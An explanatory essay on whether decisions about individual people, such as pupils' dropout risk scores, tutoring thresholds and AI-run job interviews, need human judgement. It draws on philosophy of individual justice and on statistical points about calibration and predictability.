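# Human judgement in AI decisions tailored to individual people

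## What it means to tailor a decision to a person

Schools, employers and public agencies use software to tailor decisions to individual people. For example, it can choose a pupil's next exercise, rank job applicants or flag an employee whose output has dropped. The software compares an organisation's records about one person with patterns in data about many other people, then returns a score, a label or an action.

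Some philosophers, lawyers and managers object that such a comparison cannot account for what is particular about a person, and they want humans to keep making certain decisions. In the University of Gothenburg's *Interaction between human judgment and AI*, the informatics researcher Dina Koutsikouri argues that automated systems lack a distinct kind of human intelligence that draws on emotion, experience and ethical sense as well as on patterns in data. Critics reply that teachers and recruiters generalise too, often less accurately than a formula does. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because "tailored to the individual" can mean different things.

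### Fixed rules, personalised decisions and individualised decisions

A school that wants to catch pupils before they drop out can use a fixed rule that sends a warning whenever a pupil's average grade falls below a level set in advance. Everyone below that level gets the same treatment. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) uses this example to distinguish simple warning systems from those that learn from data. Fixed rules are a common alternative to statistical systems. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), an agency without a predictive model often sorts people by hand into eligibility categories, such as the priority groups for housing vouchers. In other settings, such as bail decisions, the alternative is a judge's discretion.

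An organisation makes a personalised decision about someone by comparing recorded facts about them with patterns found in many other people. An individualised decision is based on all of the person's relevant circumstances, including any that nobody listed in advance. American courts have drawn a similar line in death penalty cases. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) describes how the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences in 1976 and required courts to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the offence.

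Cen and Raghavan treat individualisation as a matter of degree. A lending rule that uses an applicant's age, address and occupation is, for them, more individualised than one that uses only age and address. This account is fair but limited, because someone chose even the longer list of inputs before this applicant applied. They acknowledge this limit. A judge who learns during a hearing that the defendant has dependants can take that into account, whereas most data-driven rules have fixed inputs and cannot use the new information.

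The definition of an individualised decision does not require a human to make it. Humans also make decisions that are not individualised, as when a head teacher glances at the attendance register and applies a rule of thumb. Whether justice requires individualised decisions, a demand philosophers call individual justice, is a separate question.

### What goes in and what comes out

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which the state's Department of Public Instruction launched in 2012, is a well-documented example of a predictive score. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examines nearly a decade of its data. The system estimated the probability that each pupil in grades 5 to 8 would graduate on time. It used more than 40 features (recorded facts about a person that a system uses as input), including test scores,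 race, family income and the size of the school. Its training data, the past cases from which a model learns patterns, came from the five most recent year groups whose graduation outcomes the state had already observed. Because the state had to wait for those outcomes, the model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 learned from pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

To help school counsellors decide whom to see first, the department needed a threshold, a value at which a pupil's probability score changes what happens to them. It chose 0.785, with a margin of error of about 0.03 on either side. Pupils below roughly 0.755 counted as high risk, those above roughly 0.815 as low risk, and those in between as moderate. According to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), schools received a list of names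 twice a year with green, yellow or red beside each. Two pupils with nearly identical records could therefore get different colours if one scored 0.75 and the other 0.76.

The labels did separate pupils by how likely they were to graduate on time. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group did so, against 83% of the moderate group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group, though that was still most of them. The threshold was also a policy choice. Perdomo and colleagues report that the department set it to balance the number of pupils in each category. Officials could not have learned from any amount of data whether, say, a 20% risk of dropping out is high enough to act on.

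A teaching program that adapts to the pupil works on a much shorter cycle. The OECD's *Teaching for today's world* describes Singapore's Adaptive Learning System, which analyses pupils' answers, infers which concepts they have mastered and recommends what to study next. Many such programs use Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which starts from the probability that the pupil already knows a skill and revises it after every answer. The calculation allows for the chance that the pupil learns the skill while practising, guesses correctly, or slips up despite knowing it. Traditionally the pupil moves on once the estimate reaches 0.95.

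Newer programs use neural networks that instead predict whether the pupil's next answer will be correct. If pupils who know a skill still slip on one question in ten, an accurate prediction of their next answer can never exceed 0.90, so a threshold of 0.95 would keep them practising forever. In *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026) tested the same thresholds on six models, using stored data from real pupils. On records of American middle-school mathematics, a threshold of 0.80 let pupils advance in 89% of cases (a case being one pupil's work on one skill) under Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and in 11% under one of the neural models. On data from an Australian university course, the order reversed, and the neural models let everyone advance. How long a pupil practises a skill can therefore depend on which model the supplier installed.

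Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can take in free text and speech. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviews systems that read applications, identify a job's unstated requirements, reorder a shortlist and set out the evidence on each criterion. Other systems conduct the interview. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studies one made by the recruitment company micro1, with which two of the paper's four authors are affiliated. The system generates a list of skills and an interview plan from the employer's job description. It then interviews the candidate for 30 to 40 minutes, composing follow-up questions during the conversation. The recruiter gets a rating for each skill on a four-point scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior", an overall score from 0 to 100, a score from automated proctoring,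 and a link to the video and transcript.

These systems fit the definitions a little less neatly. A language model learns mainly from a vast amount of text rather than from records of past applicants, so the comparison with other people is less direct than in Wisconsin. An open conversation also lets a candidate mention something that no form asked about, such as a year spent nursing a relative. But the report reduces the conversation to ratings of the listed skills. The other details remain in the transcript, and Aka and colleagues note that recruiters typically do not open the link to it.

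### Informing, recommending and deciding

The same score can influence a decision to very different degrees, depending on how an organisation uses it. A system informs when it shows someone a score or summary and leaves the response open. It recommends when it proposes a particular action, and it decides when its output takes effect without anyone choosing to act on it. A tutoring program that moves pupils on when they cross a threshold is deciding, though only about the next exercise. Wisconsin's system was somewhere between informing and recommending, because the department advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils first but did not require it.

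A system's formal role may differ from its role in practice. Liu and colleagues cite a large pilot study in which employment caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested the best programme for each jobseeker. A tool can also have more influence than its formal role suggests. In one of the two experiments by Aka and colleagues, a single junior engineering post drew 34,493 applications. Recruiters formally chose the shortlist, but with so many applications they could concentrate on candidates who had cleared the platform's pass mark. If nobody opens an applicant's file, the pass mark has determined the outcome. Laws that require a person to review automated decisions face this problem.

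In recruitment, software may act on its own at one stage and have no influence at another. Zhao and Wei therefore grade what a system may do within the workflow (observe, recommend, prepare or execute) separately from who makes the final employment decision. A program might search for candidates and write to them unprompted while a manager still decides whom to hire. None of the 40 works they coded established that software can safely make the final decision.

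### How common these systems are

Estimates for workplaces depend heavily on what the survey counts. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) covers software that wholly or partly automates managers' tasks, with or without AI, including scheduling software. In its survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, 90% in the United States worked for firms with at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. In the four European countries, 35% worked for firms with tools that evaluate workers, the type closest to decisions about warnings and dismissals. The overall figure was lower in a study for the European Commission, which Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews. It found that a quarter of Europe's workplaces automate decisions that managers traditionally made.

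The OECD's 2024 survey of lower secondary teachers found that about one in three had used AI in their work. Of those, 26% used it to assess or mark pupils' work and 25% to review data on participation or performance. Fewer than one in ten of all teachers therefore used AI for marking, though the OECD thinks that teachers' use of AI has probably grown since. Because the survey asked teachers about their own use, it probably misses much of what districts and states run themselves. Early warning systems like Wisconsin's, some of which are simple rules, were in place in about half of American public schools by 2014–15.

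### Amina

Amina is an invented pupil whose attendance fell to 80% while she cared for her mother, who was ill and has now recovered. Her school's predictive system estimates that she has a 30% chance of leaving school early.

The system has her attendance figure, her marks and some facts about her school. It doesn't have the reason she was away, or the fact that the reason no longer applies. A pupil with identical records who skipped lessons out of boredom gets the same 30%. That score may still be accurate for the group, meaning that about 30 of every 100 pupils who receive it leave school early.

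Amina's teacher knows about her mother's illness and recovery. But the teacher may remember only a handful of pupils who left, while the system draws on the outcomes of thousands of former pupils. The teacher also can't be sure what will happen to Amina, because her mother could fall ill again, and the lessons Amina missed may hold her back even if her mother stays well.

A fixed rule might send a letter to every family whose child's attendance is below 85%, including Amina's. Under a personalised decision, Amina gets a mentor if the school offers one to anyone with a risk of 25% or more, but not if the school sets the threshold at 35%, even though nothing about her has changed. An individualised decision would start by asking her what happened.

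The school could add a feature for pupils who care for a relative, but it would have to ask every pupil, and the model couldn't be trained on the answers until those pupils had graduated or left, which takes years on Wisconsin's timetable. By then, some other pupil will have a reason that nobody thought to list.

### Three claims behind the call for a human decision

People who want a teacher, and not a system, to decide what happens to Amina tend to run three claims together.

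One is that the system misses relevant facts. It clearly does in Amina's case. For the claim to hold generally, such facts must be common or important enough to change many decisions, and the recorded features must not already reflect them indirectly. For instance, a block of absences that ends abruptly may reveal much of what the teacher knows. Researchers can investigate this by measuring how well predictions match outcomes and how much extra information would improve them.

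Whether people notice those facts and use them well is a separate question. Amina's teacher might never ask, or might hear about the illness and conclude that the family is unstable, which would make the decision worse. In the University of Gothenburg piece, Koutsikouri says that picking up a specific detail about a patient can be crucial for emergency staff. She also says that people tend to think they understand human decisions better than they do, and that the mind often remains a black box. If teachers do not learn and weigh what the database lacks, its gaps are no reason to prefer a teacher. Comparing human and automated decisions on the same cases would help show whether teachers do this.

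The remaining claim is that a person is owed a human decision however accurate the system is. Suppose the school's model came to predict better than any teacher, even in cases involving illness. Someone could still hold that Amina should be able to explain herself to a person who must answer to her. Cen and Raghavan draw on a related idea, dignity as respect for what is particular about each individual, but they do not require a human decision. They would allow a data-driven rule if the decision-maker first takes care, in proportion to the possible harm, to rule out that the person is an exception to it. Error rates cannot refute the claim that a human decision is owed, because that claim does not depend on accuracy. Its defenders have to accept, though, that a human decision may sometimes be worse for Amina.

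## The argument that only a person can judge a case on its own merits

Some philosophers and lawyers draw a general lesson from gaps like the one in Amina's record. They hold that a just decision about someone needs a human to make it, because an automated system can never allow for everything that might matter. Their argument has four premises:

- A just decision about someone takes account of whatever is relevant in their case.
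- Nobody can list beforehand everything that could turn out to be relevant.
- A trained system applies patterns from earlier cases.
- A person can recognise a relevant consideration that is new.

The argument's first premise is the demand for individual justice, which requires assessing each case on its own merits and not only by generalising from earlier ones. Not everyone accepts this. A school might prefer a fixed attendance rule that ignores some relevant circumstances, because families can predict how it will work and staff can't bend it for their favourites. The conclusion also may not follow from the premises. Even if people can recognise new considerations, a system might be able to do so too, using what it learned from earlier cases to respond to a new fact.

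### Equity and individual justice

The argument dates back to at least the fourth century BC. In book V, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that laws are general and that human conduct is too varied for a general statement to always be right. A lawmaker therefore writes for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes give the wrong result. Aristotle attributes these errors to the variety of human conduct, not to the law or the lawmaker. His remedy is equity, the correction of a law where its generality makes it go wrong. A judge who meets such a case should decide it as the lawmaker would have if they had known about it. Aristotle compares equity to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

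Suppose Amina's school wrote its attendance rule to reach pupils who are losing interest in school. A head teacher who knows why Amina was away can ask what the rule is for and decide not to send her family the letter. The head still relies on the rule, because its purpose shows that Amina's case falls outside it. Equity has defenders today, including Tasioulas (2024), who recalls in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* his earlier defence of a strong role for equity and mercy in court decisions.

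In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), the Oxford computer scientist Reuben Binns applies the idea to machine learning. He quotes Aristotle on the limits of general statements and distinguishes individual justice from consistency and non-discrimination, which people easily confuse with it.

Consistency means that similar cases get similar outcomes. Most predictive models achieve this automatically, because the same inputs produce the same score until someone retrains the model. Amina and the pupil who skipped lessons out of boredom get the same score, so the school has been consistent as far as their records go. But consistency doesn't settle which similarities matter. Binns imagines two college applicants with the same exam score, one of whom sat the exam in a second language. Whether the college should treat them as alike depends on what it wants the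 score to measure.

One measure of consistency, called individual fairness, requires that people who are similar in the ways that matter for the task get similar outcomes. Binns argues that, despite its name, it does not deliver individual justice. Once designers have chosen the features and how to measure similarity, the model still assesses each person by what happened to earlier people with the same features. Each person is therefore still compared with a group, though a smaller one than "girls" or "pupils from poor families".

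Non-discrimination concerns how groups such as men and women fare. Even if a school adjusted its model to make errors equally often for boys and girls, Amina's record would still not contain her reason for being away. A teacher could also listen carefully to every pupil and still judge boys more harshly.

Binns (2022) concludes in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that individual justice "can only be meaningfully served through human judgment". German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. As Binns describes it, a particular case may require new kinds of information and new reasoning, so anyone committed to individual justice cannot limit a decision to a fixed range of inputs. He also warns that organisations may apply human judgement unevenly. If Amina's teachers reconsidered a score only when a parent phoned the school, pupils whose parents did not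 phone would get less individual justice. Scores would also be less consistent, because another pupil with an equally good reason for a change would keep the original score.

### Judgement and reckoning

While Binns is mainly concerned with what a system leaves out, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith is concerned with what a computer does with the information it has. In a 2019 book he contrasts judgement, which is committed and sensitive to context, with reckoning, the calculation that today's computers perform. Smith thinks that people who talk about face recognition or algorithmic decision-making are interpreting what the computer does. He doesn't credit the computer with any understanding of its own, and he puts such terms in corner marks as a reminder.

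*Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, by the management scholars Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, applies the contrast between judgement and reckoning to organisations. Its account of judgement comes largely from the American philosopher John Dewey. In this account, someone judging a puzzling situation imagines where different actions would lead, weighs them with empathy for the people affected, and finds out which values are at stake. In reckoning, the data count as correct descriptions of the world, and values enter only as goals set beforehand.

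This strengthens the premise that nobody can list everything relevant, because it covers values as well as facts. Suppose software flags an employee whose output has fallen, and her manager learns that she spent the month training two new colleagues. The manager now has a new fact and a reason to ask whether output was the right thing to measure. A model trained to predict output can't be used to answer that question, because its designers settled it when they chose what the model would predict.

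Moser and colleagues worry about how relying on reckoning affects people over time. They argue that decisions shape morality as well as being shaped by it, because ways of settling conflicts that seem to work become accepted. Managers who come to regard a score as a judgement may stop exercising their own judgement and forget that the two differ. Moser and colleagues therefore urge business schools to teach judgement and stop encouraging its replacement. Their argument is conceptual, so it cannot show how often this prediction about managers' habits comes true.

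Their example from the COVID-19 pandemic complicates the division between people and machines, because it shows that human governments can reckon too. They write that officials in some countries kept questioning the data behind epidemic models and weighed the social and economic costs of restrictions, while in others, figures such as the virus's reproduction number and hospital capacity determined the measures.

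### The statistical individual

In *Artificial intelligence and identity*, the philosophers Bjerring and Busch (2024) use the term "statistical individual" for the picture of a person on which this kind of calculation depends. It consists of the features that place someone in a reference class (the group of people with whom a model compares them) and the further properties that the model infers from that membership. A model with 100 inputs gives a more detailed picture than one with 10, but it builds the picture in the same way. By contrast, people ordinarily think about who they are in terms of a body and a mind that continue through time, and a life story that connects what happened to them with what they do next.

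Bjerring and Busch give the example of a man whose bank refuses him a loan because of past overdrafts and late payments. In the bank's model, these raise the probability that he will default, but he says he learned from them how to manage money and is careful now as a result. The same events support opposite expectations about whether he will repay, depending on how they fit into the rest of his life.

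Some features have no obvious place in a life story. ASTA, an algorithm Denmark no longer uses, estimated a jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment from 50 inputs, including whether the person let the job centre send text messages, the average time of day of their meetings there, and the longitude of their home. Bjerring and Busch accept that such facts may help to predict unemployment, since someone who never books a morning meeting may find normal working hours difficult. But someone who can't receive text messages may only be without a phone for a while, and the input doesn't distinguish that person from one who avoids technology.

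A decision is not unjust merely because two pictures of a person differ. Bjerring and Busch acknowledge that the predictions are often accurate, and a borrower can sincerely believe that he has learned his lesson and then default. Their stronger point is that what a past event means for someone's future can depend on how it connects to other events, and a record of the event may not include that connection. Amina was absent because of an illness that is over, while her classmate was absent out of boredom and may be just as bored next term. But to use that difference, a teacher needs some general beliefs about how illness and boredom affect attendance.

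### Schauer's objection

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer objects that nobody can judge an individual without generalising. A court believes even an eyewitness to a single event because people with good eyesight who stand nearby in daylight usually report such events correctly. Without such general beliefs, her testimony would be worthless. Schauer concludes that individual and statistical assessments differ only in degree. *Differences That Make a Difference* likewise describes profiling as a universal feature of human thought and practice, done by intuition as well as by data mining.

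In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, the philosopher Renée Jorgensen describes the form of a statistical prediction. A person has feature G, and a proportion x of other people with G turned out to have F, so the tool assigns a probability of about x that this person will have F too. In Amina's case, G is her school record, F is leaving school early and x is 0.3. Her teacher reasons that pupils who miss school because a parent is ill usually come back when the parent recovers. That inference has the same form with a different G, and the teacher's estimate of x may come from two or three families.

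Schauer's objection defeats the most demanding version of individual justice, which Binns describes as assessing a case while ignoring anything learned from similar earlier cases. No judge or teacher could do that. Someone with no general beliefs about illness would have no reason to think that the mother's recovery mattered.

The best reply is that everyone generalises, but a person can choose which generalisations are relevant after learning about the case. Wisconsin's officials chose their system's features before it scored any pupils. A teacher can hear what happened first, then draw on anything she knows about illness, families or bus timetables. If her general beliefs conflict, she can look for a fact that helps her decide between them. For example, pupils usually return when a parent recovers, but pupils who miss a fifth of their lessons often fall behind, so she might ask Amina whether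 she has caught up.

With this reply, the argument is about whether a decision-maker can weigh considerations that were not set in advance, which a system with fixed inputs cannot do. Aristotle's judge fits this version well, because he follows the general law unless an unforeseen fact gives him a reason to depart from it.

Jorgensen also argues that before intentionally harming someone, a decision-maker needs resilient confidence, meaning that few new facts would push it below the level required for acting. Amina's 30% is fragile, since a sentence from her teacher could change it, so the school has good reason to ask questions before using the score to, say, keep her out of an exam course. But a teacher's hunch may be equally fragile, so the need for resilience is a reason to find out more whether a person or an AI made the first assessment.

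### What treating someone as an individual requires

People who object to scores often say they want the school or employer to treat them as individuals. Philosophers have explained what this means in several ways, and most of these explanations allow statistical prediction.

According to Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, you treat someone as an individual if and only if all the relevant information reasonably available to you informs your treatment of them. Munch and Knudsen quote and criticise this definition in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*. Amina's school fails this test if it acts on her score without asking why she was away, because asking is easy. A teacher who refused to look at the score would also fail, since Lippert-Rasmussen explicitly includes statistical information. The definition does not require a human, so a system that received Amina's explanation and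 used it properly could satisfy it.

The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson objects that this turns a specific way of wronging someone into a general duty to handle evidence carefully. In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), he permits generalisation but requires recognition respect, which means giving weight to a person's standing as an autonomous person, someone who shapes their own life, when deciding how to act towards them. Amina's school would fail to show this respect if it overlooked her decision to care for her mother, or treated her leaving school as settled when the choice is partly hers. *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* develops this autonomy account further.

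If respect is an attitude that only people can have, Eidelson's account requires people somewhere in the process, but not necessarily to decide every case. Staff might show respect through the procedure they design, for instance by letting every pupil explain an absence before the school acts on it. Munch and Knudsen doubt that autonomy captures what is distinctive about individuality. Someone who wrongfully locks you up disregards your autonomy but may know well who you are and what you are like.

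Jorgensen's account comes from criminal law, where judges sometimes insist on evidence about the defendant's own conduct. In *United States v. Shonubi*, a court convicted Charles Shonubi of smuggling heroin into the country on eight trips, though officers had found drugs on him only once. To estimate the total for sentencing, the court first multiplied the amount found on him by eight. After an appeal, prosecutors used statistics on seizures from other smugglers at the same airport. In 1997 Judge Newman sent the case back again because the figures concerned drug trafficking in general, not Shonubi.

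Jorgensen argues that a more personalised estimate would not answer this complaint, because statistical tools can already tailor a sentence closely to someone's features. On her view, the right to individual treatment is a claim to a fair share of the law's benefits and burdens, so wrongdoing by some people never justifies extra burdens on others who resemble them. She sets three conditions for using a fact as a predictor: people must be able to control it deliberately, its use must be open enough for them to criticise, and any unavoidable burden must bring greater benefits to the people who bear it. She allows prediction in principle but suspects that few predictive tools in criminal law meet all three conditions.

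Jorgensen confines her formal account to criminal law, though she thinks a similar moral claim may apply elsewhere. If it extends to schools, race and family income fail the control condition, and Wisconsin's system used both. Attendance is more complicated because the bored pupil can control it, but Amina had little choice while her mother was ill. A disciplinary warning would therefore burden her unfairly, whereas offering her a mentor would do her little harm and might help. The same reasoning applies whether a person or a program makes the decision, so a teacher who issued the same warning on the same grounds would burden Amina just as unfairly.

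Munch and Knudsen propose that treating people as individuals means taking proper notice of them as agents, whose beliefs, desires and intentions cause what they do. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects Muhammad because his name suggests that he belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate. Membership of that group doesn't explain how Muhammad will act. They also describe a father in an emergency room who grabs the first person he sees in a white coat to help his sick son. The father generalises too, but being a doctor explains both why someone wears the coat and why they are likely to help. Munch and Knudsen can therefore accept Schauer's point that everyone generalises and still object to some generalisations.

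Amina's attendance figure is poor evidence of this kind. The bored pupil's skipped lessons may show a wish to leave, but Amina missed school because she decided to look after her mother, so her absences show little about her wish to stay. Munch and Knudsen add that people act as members of groups. If Amina's family agreed together that she should stay at home, the school would be wrong to treat the absences as her choice alone. Munch and Knudsen regard failing to treat someone as an individual as basically a failure of evidence, which may or may not also be a moral wrong. A human can therefore fail to treat Amina as an individual, and a program that used the right evidence might succeed.

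Critics of scoring cannot use any of these accounts to show that a human must decide every case. The idea of treating people as individuals may not even explain why stereotyping is wrong. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly examines the theory that stereotyping is wrong if and only if it fails to treat people as individuals, and finds it inadequate on every interpretation.

### Language models and facts that nobody listed

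Language models are a stronger challenge to the argument because they do not need a fixed list of features. Suppose Amina writes two sentences about her mother's illness and recovery, and her school gives them to a language model along with her record. The model can output a prediction that the absences will probably not recur and a suggestion to check whether she has caught up. No designer had to list a parent's illness as a feature, and the school did not have to wait years for outcomes to train on. Binns made his claim about human judgement before schools and employers had easy access to such models.

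Language models do apply patterns from earlier material, and Bjerring and Busch count transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, among the statistical methods that produce statistical individuals. But this supports the conclusion only if learned patterns prevent a system from responding to new facts. A fact may be new because no form included a question about it, or because nothing like it has ever happened. A parent's illness is new only in the first sense, and language models can respond to facts of that kind. A model might fail to handle a circumstance without any precedent, but so might a teacher, who has to start from what she already knows.

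The model can use only the information it receives. A teacher may notice that Amina looks exhausted, or hear about the illness from a neighbour, without anyone entering it into a system. Software can ask questions, as the AI interviewer studied by Aka and colleagues does, but that system still rates the answers on skills chosen beforehand. So an employer can buy a model that reads anything a candidate says and still base the decision on a fixed list. A human reviewer who sees only a score and a menu of permitted reasons for changing it is limited in the same way.

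The argument therefore still holds against procedures with fixed inputs. If a decision ought to reflect whatever is relevant to a person, such a procedure should not settle it alone. Adding a teacher who talks to Amina is one way to bring in other information, and often the obvious one. But the premises no longer show that it is the only way, so they do not support Binns's stronger claim that individual justice needs human judgement.

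Defenders of that claim can reply that language models produce plausible text and do not judge, perhaps meaning that the text sounds right without reflecting the relevant considerations. This is a serious worry, because a fluent sentence about the mother's illness doesn't prove that the illness affected the recommendation. The school could test this by changing her recovery to a relapse, or by removing the explanation, and checking whether the recommendation changes as it should. It could also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as Amina's spelling. If the model fails these tests, the school has good reason not to rely on it. If it passes across a wide range of cases, the objection is much weaker for cases like those. Teachers' explanations need similar scrutiny, since, as Moser and colleagues point out, people often justify decisions only after making them.

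Smith's contrast supports a different reading, on which good performance is not enough. Judgement in his sense involves commitment, and on this view a language model is not committed to anything, even when it recommends exactly what a wise teacher would have chosen. Tests on Amina's case cannot refute this view, because it is a claim about what judging is. But the view doesn't show that the model has overlooked anything about her. To conclude that a person must decide, defenders of this view also need a moral reason why the school owes Amina a judgement as well as a sound, well-informed decision. They must also hold people to the same standard, by which a head teacher who approves a list of names without reading the files has not judged Amina either.

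## How closely a model can fit one person

Amina will either leave school early or stay, and her score of 30% is compatible with both, so nobody can check it from her outcome alone. The school can only check how often pupils with that score leave. Her score therefore depends on who those other pupils are and what the school has recorded about them.

### Calibration and the choice of comparison group

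Suppose the school's system gives 100 pupils, including Amina, a score of 30%, and 30 of them leave early. Statisticians call the score calibrated because it matches the share of pupils who left.

Now the supplier adds a feature that records whether a pupil's absences have stopped. Of the 100 pupils, 60 are attending normally again, and 6 of them leave. The other 40 are still missing lessons, and 24 of them leave. The new model gives the first group a score of 10% and the second group 60%. These scores are also calibrated, because they match the share of each group that leaves, and the total number of leavers is still 30. Amina returned to normal attendance when her mother recovered, so her score falls from 30% to 10%, although nothing about her has changed. If the school's threshold for a mentor is 25%, she loses her mentor.

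Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Amina belongs to many groups: pupils with 80% attendance, pupils whose absences have stopped, pupils who missed the start of algebra, pupils with a parent who may fall ill again. Each group has its own rate of leaving, and probability theory doesn't determine which rate applies to her. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

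However, the narrower the group, the less reliable its frequency. If 60% of a group of 4,000 former pupils left, the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points. In a group of 40, it is about 15 points. With enough features, Amina might share her group with only five former pupils, and one more or one fewer leaving would change the frequency by 20 points. With a few more features, she would be alone in it. Predictive models get around this by assuming that, say, a drop in attendance has a similar effect on pupils who differ in other ways. This lets them produce a precise score for a combination of features that no earlier pupil had, but the score's accuracy depends on that assumption.

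The second set of scores is still better than the first. One standard way to measure this is to count leaving as 1 and staying as 0, then average the squared difference between each pupil's score and what happened. The average is 0.21 when everyone gets 30% and 0.15 after the split, so the new feature removes about 29% of the error. Statisticians would say it explains about 29% of the variance.

The scores improved predictions for the group, but not for every pupil in it. The old 30% was closer to what happened for 22 pupils: 6 with a score of 10% who left, and 16 with a score of 60% who stayed. Calibration by itself is also a weak requirement. A system that gave every pupil the school's average rate of leaving would be perfectly calibrated, but the school couldn't use it to distinguish one pupil's risk from another's.

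### Why equally accurate models disagree about the same person

Suppose a second supplier offers the school a model that uses marks instead of the pattern of absences. It also gives 60 of the 100 pupils a score of 10% and the other 40 a score of 60%, and both scores are calibrated. By any overall measure the two models are equally good. But they don't sort the same pupils into the same groups:

| | Marks model: 10% | Marks model: 60% |
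|---|---|---|
| **Absence model: 10%** | 40 pupils, 1 leaves | 20 pupils, 5 leave |
| **Absence model: 60%** | 20 pupils, 5 leave | 20 pupils, 19 leave |

For 40 of the 100 pupils, one model gives 10% and the other gives 60%. Amina is one of them, in the top right of the table, if she fell behind while she was away. A quarter of the pupils in her position leave, so neither score describes them well. A model that used both features would give her 25%, but a third feature could divide her group again and change her score.

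A school with both models could at least see the conflict and talk to those 40 pupils first. A school with only one would not know that the other supplier's model would have scored Amina six times as high, or a sixth as high, depending on which model it had bought.

Models can also differ because of changes much smaller than the choice of features. Cen and Raghavan point out that adding a single case to the training data or slightly changing the goal that the model optimises can produce a very different rule. Each rule has its own exceptions, and a decision-maker who could identify them in advance would already have corrected the rule.

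Cen and Raghavan add that software repeats its mistakes. If a popular hiring program underrates an applicant, it may do so at every company that uses it. Human recruiters tend to make different mistakes, so one of them may hire her. Employers could restore some of that variety by using different models. An applicant's chances would then depend partly on which model each employer bought, but one model's low score wouldn't count against her at every company.

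### Four ways a model can miss someone

Cen and Raghavan describe four ways a person can be an exception to a model. The cause determines whether collecting more data, a remedy people often suggest, will work.

Sampling bias means that some kinds of people appear too rarely in the training data. If a medical data set contains only one patient with a rare condition, a wrong prediction for that patient barely raises the model's average error, so training to reduce that average does little to correct it. A model trained on school records that include only a few young carers has the same weakness. More data can fix this, but only if it includes more young carers.

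Limited capacity means that the model is too simple for the pattern. For example, missing a few days might barely affect a pupil's chance of finishing school, while the risk of dropping out climbs steeply once absences pass a tenth of the year. A model that can only fit a straight line will be wrong about many pupils, and extra records will only help it find the best straight line more exactly. The remedy is a more flexible model. More data helps indirectly by making a flexible model workable, because with few cases such a model will fit chance features of its training data as if they were patterns.

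Distribution shift happens when a model is used on a population that differs from the one it was trained on. Cen and Raghavan's example is a tool trained on American criminal cases and used in Britain. The passage of time can also cause it. Wisconsin's dropout model for 2020–21 was trained on records of pupils who reached eighth grade years before the pandemic. Adding more old records can't fix this. The school needs outcomes from the new conditions, which arrive only after it has made decisions about the first pupils affected.

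The fourth cause is unobserved facts, which Cen and Raghavan call partial observability. A computer science department that selects graduate students only by their undergraduate subject and marks will treat two history graduates with the same marks as alike, even if one has spent five years writing software. Amina and her bored classmate also have identical records, and collecting the same features for a million more pupils would never separate them. A new feature might, but no feature can record something that hasn't happened yet, such as a relapse of Amina's mother's illness next spring.

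### What 13,000 facts about a family could predict

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested how well a very long list of features can predict life outcomes. The challenge used data from a study that followed American children born in large cities around 2000, with interviews and assessments at birth and at ages one, three, five and nine. The data covered 4,242 families and included almost 13,000 variables.

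The organisers invited researchers to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's school marks and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The 160 teams saw the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld, so a team could not do well by memorising the data.

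The best predictions explained only about 20% of the variance in school marks and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. Both figures are below the 29% explained by the single invented feature in Amina's school. A simple statistical model with four predictors chosen by a specialist did almost as well as the winning entries.

The teams used many different techniques, but their predictions were closer to one another than to what happened to the children. The models largely agreed about each child and were wrong about the same children, which suggests they all lacked the same information.

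The Challenge's design limits what it can show. Models had to learn from 13,000 variables on only about 4,000 families, many answers were missing, and six years passed between the last data and the outcomes. A system with more families and more recent records might do better. To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They separate learning error, which a better method or more cases could reduce, from irreducible error, which remains even for the best possible model with the given features. Irreducible error can come from events after the data collection or from circumstances the survey never measured. They conclude that researchers should expect many life outcomes to remain hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large data sets.

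Such predictions can still be useful. A school with ten mentoring places can use labels like Wisconsin's to choose which pupils to offer them to. But the predictions are weak support for a confident statement about any one pupil.

### Digital twins

Language models can take in far more information about a person than a table of features can hold. A digital twin is a language model given information about a real person and asked to answer as that person would. Studies of digital twins test how much detailed information about a person improves a model's predictions, because researchers can compare each prediction with the person's own answer. But the predictions are usually of answers to questions, so these studies can't show how well a model predicts whether a pupil will leave school or an applicant will do the job well.

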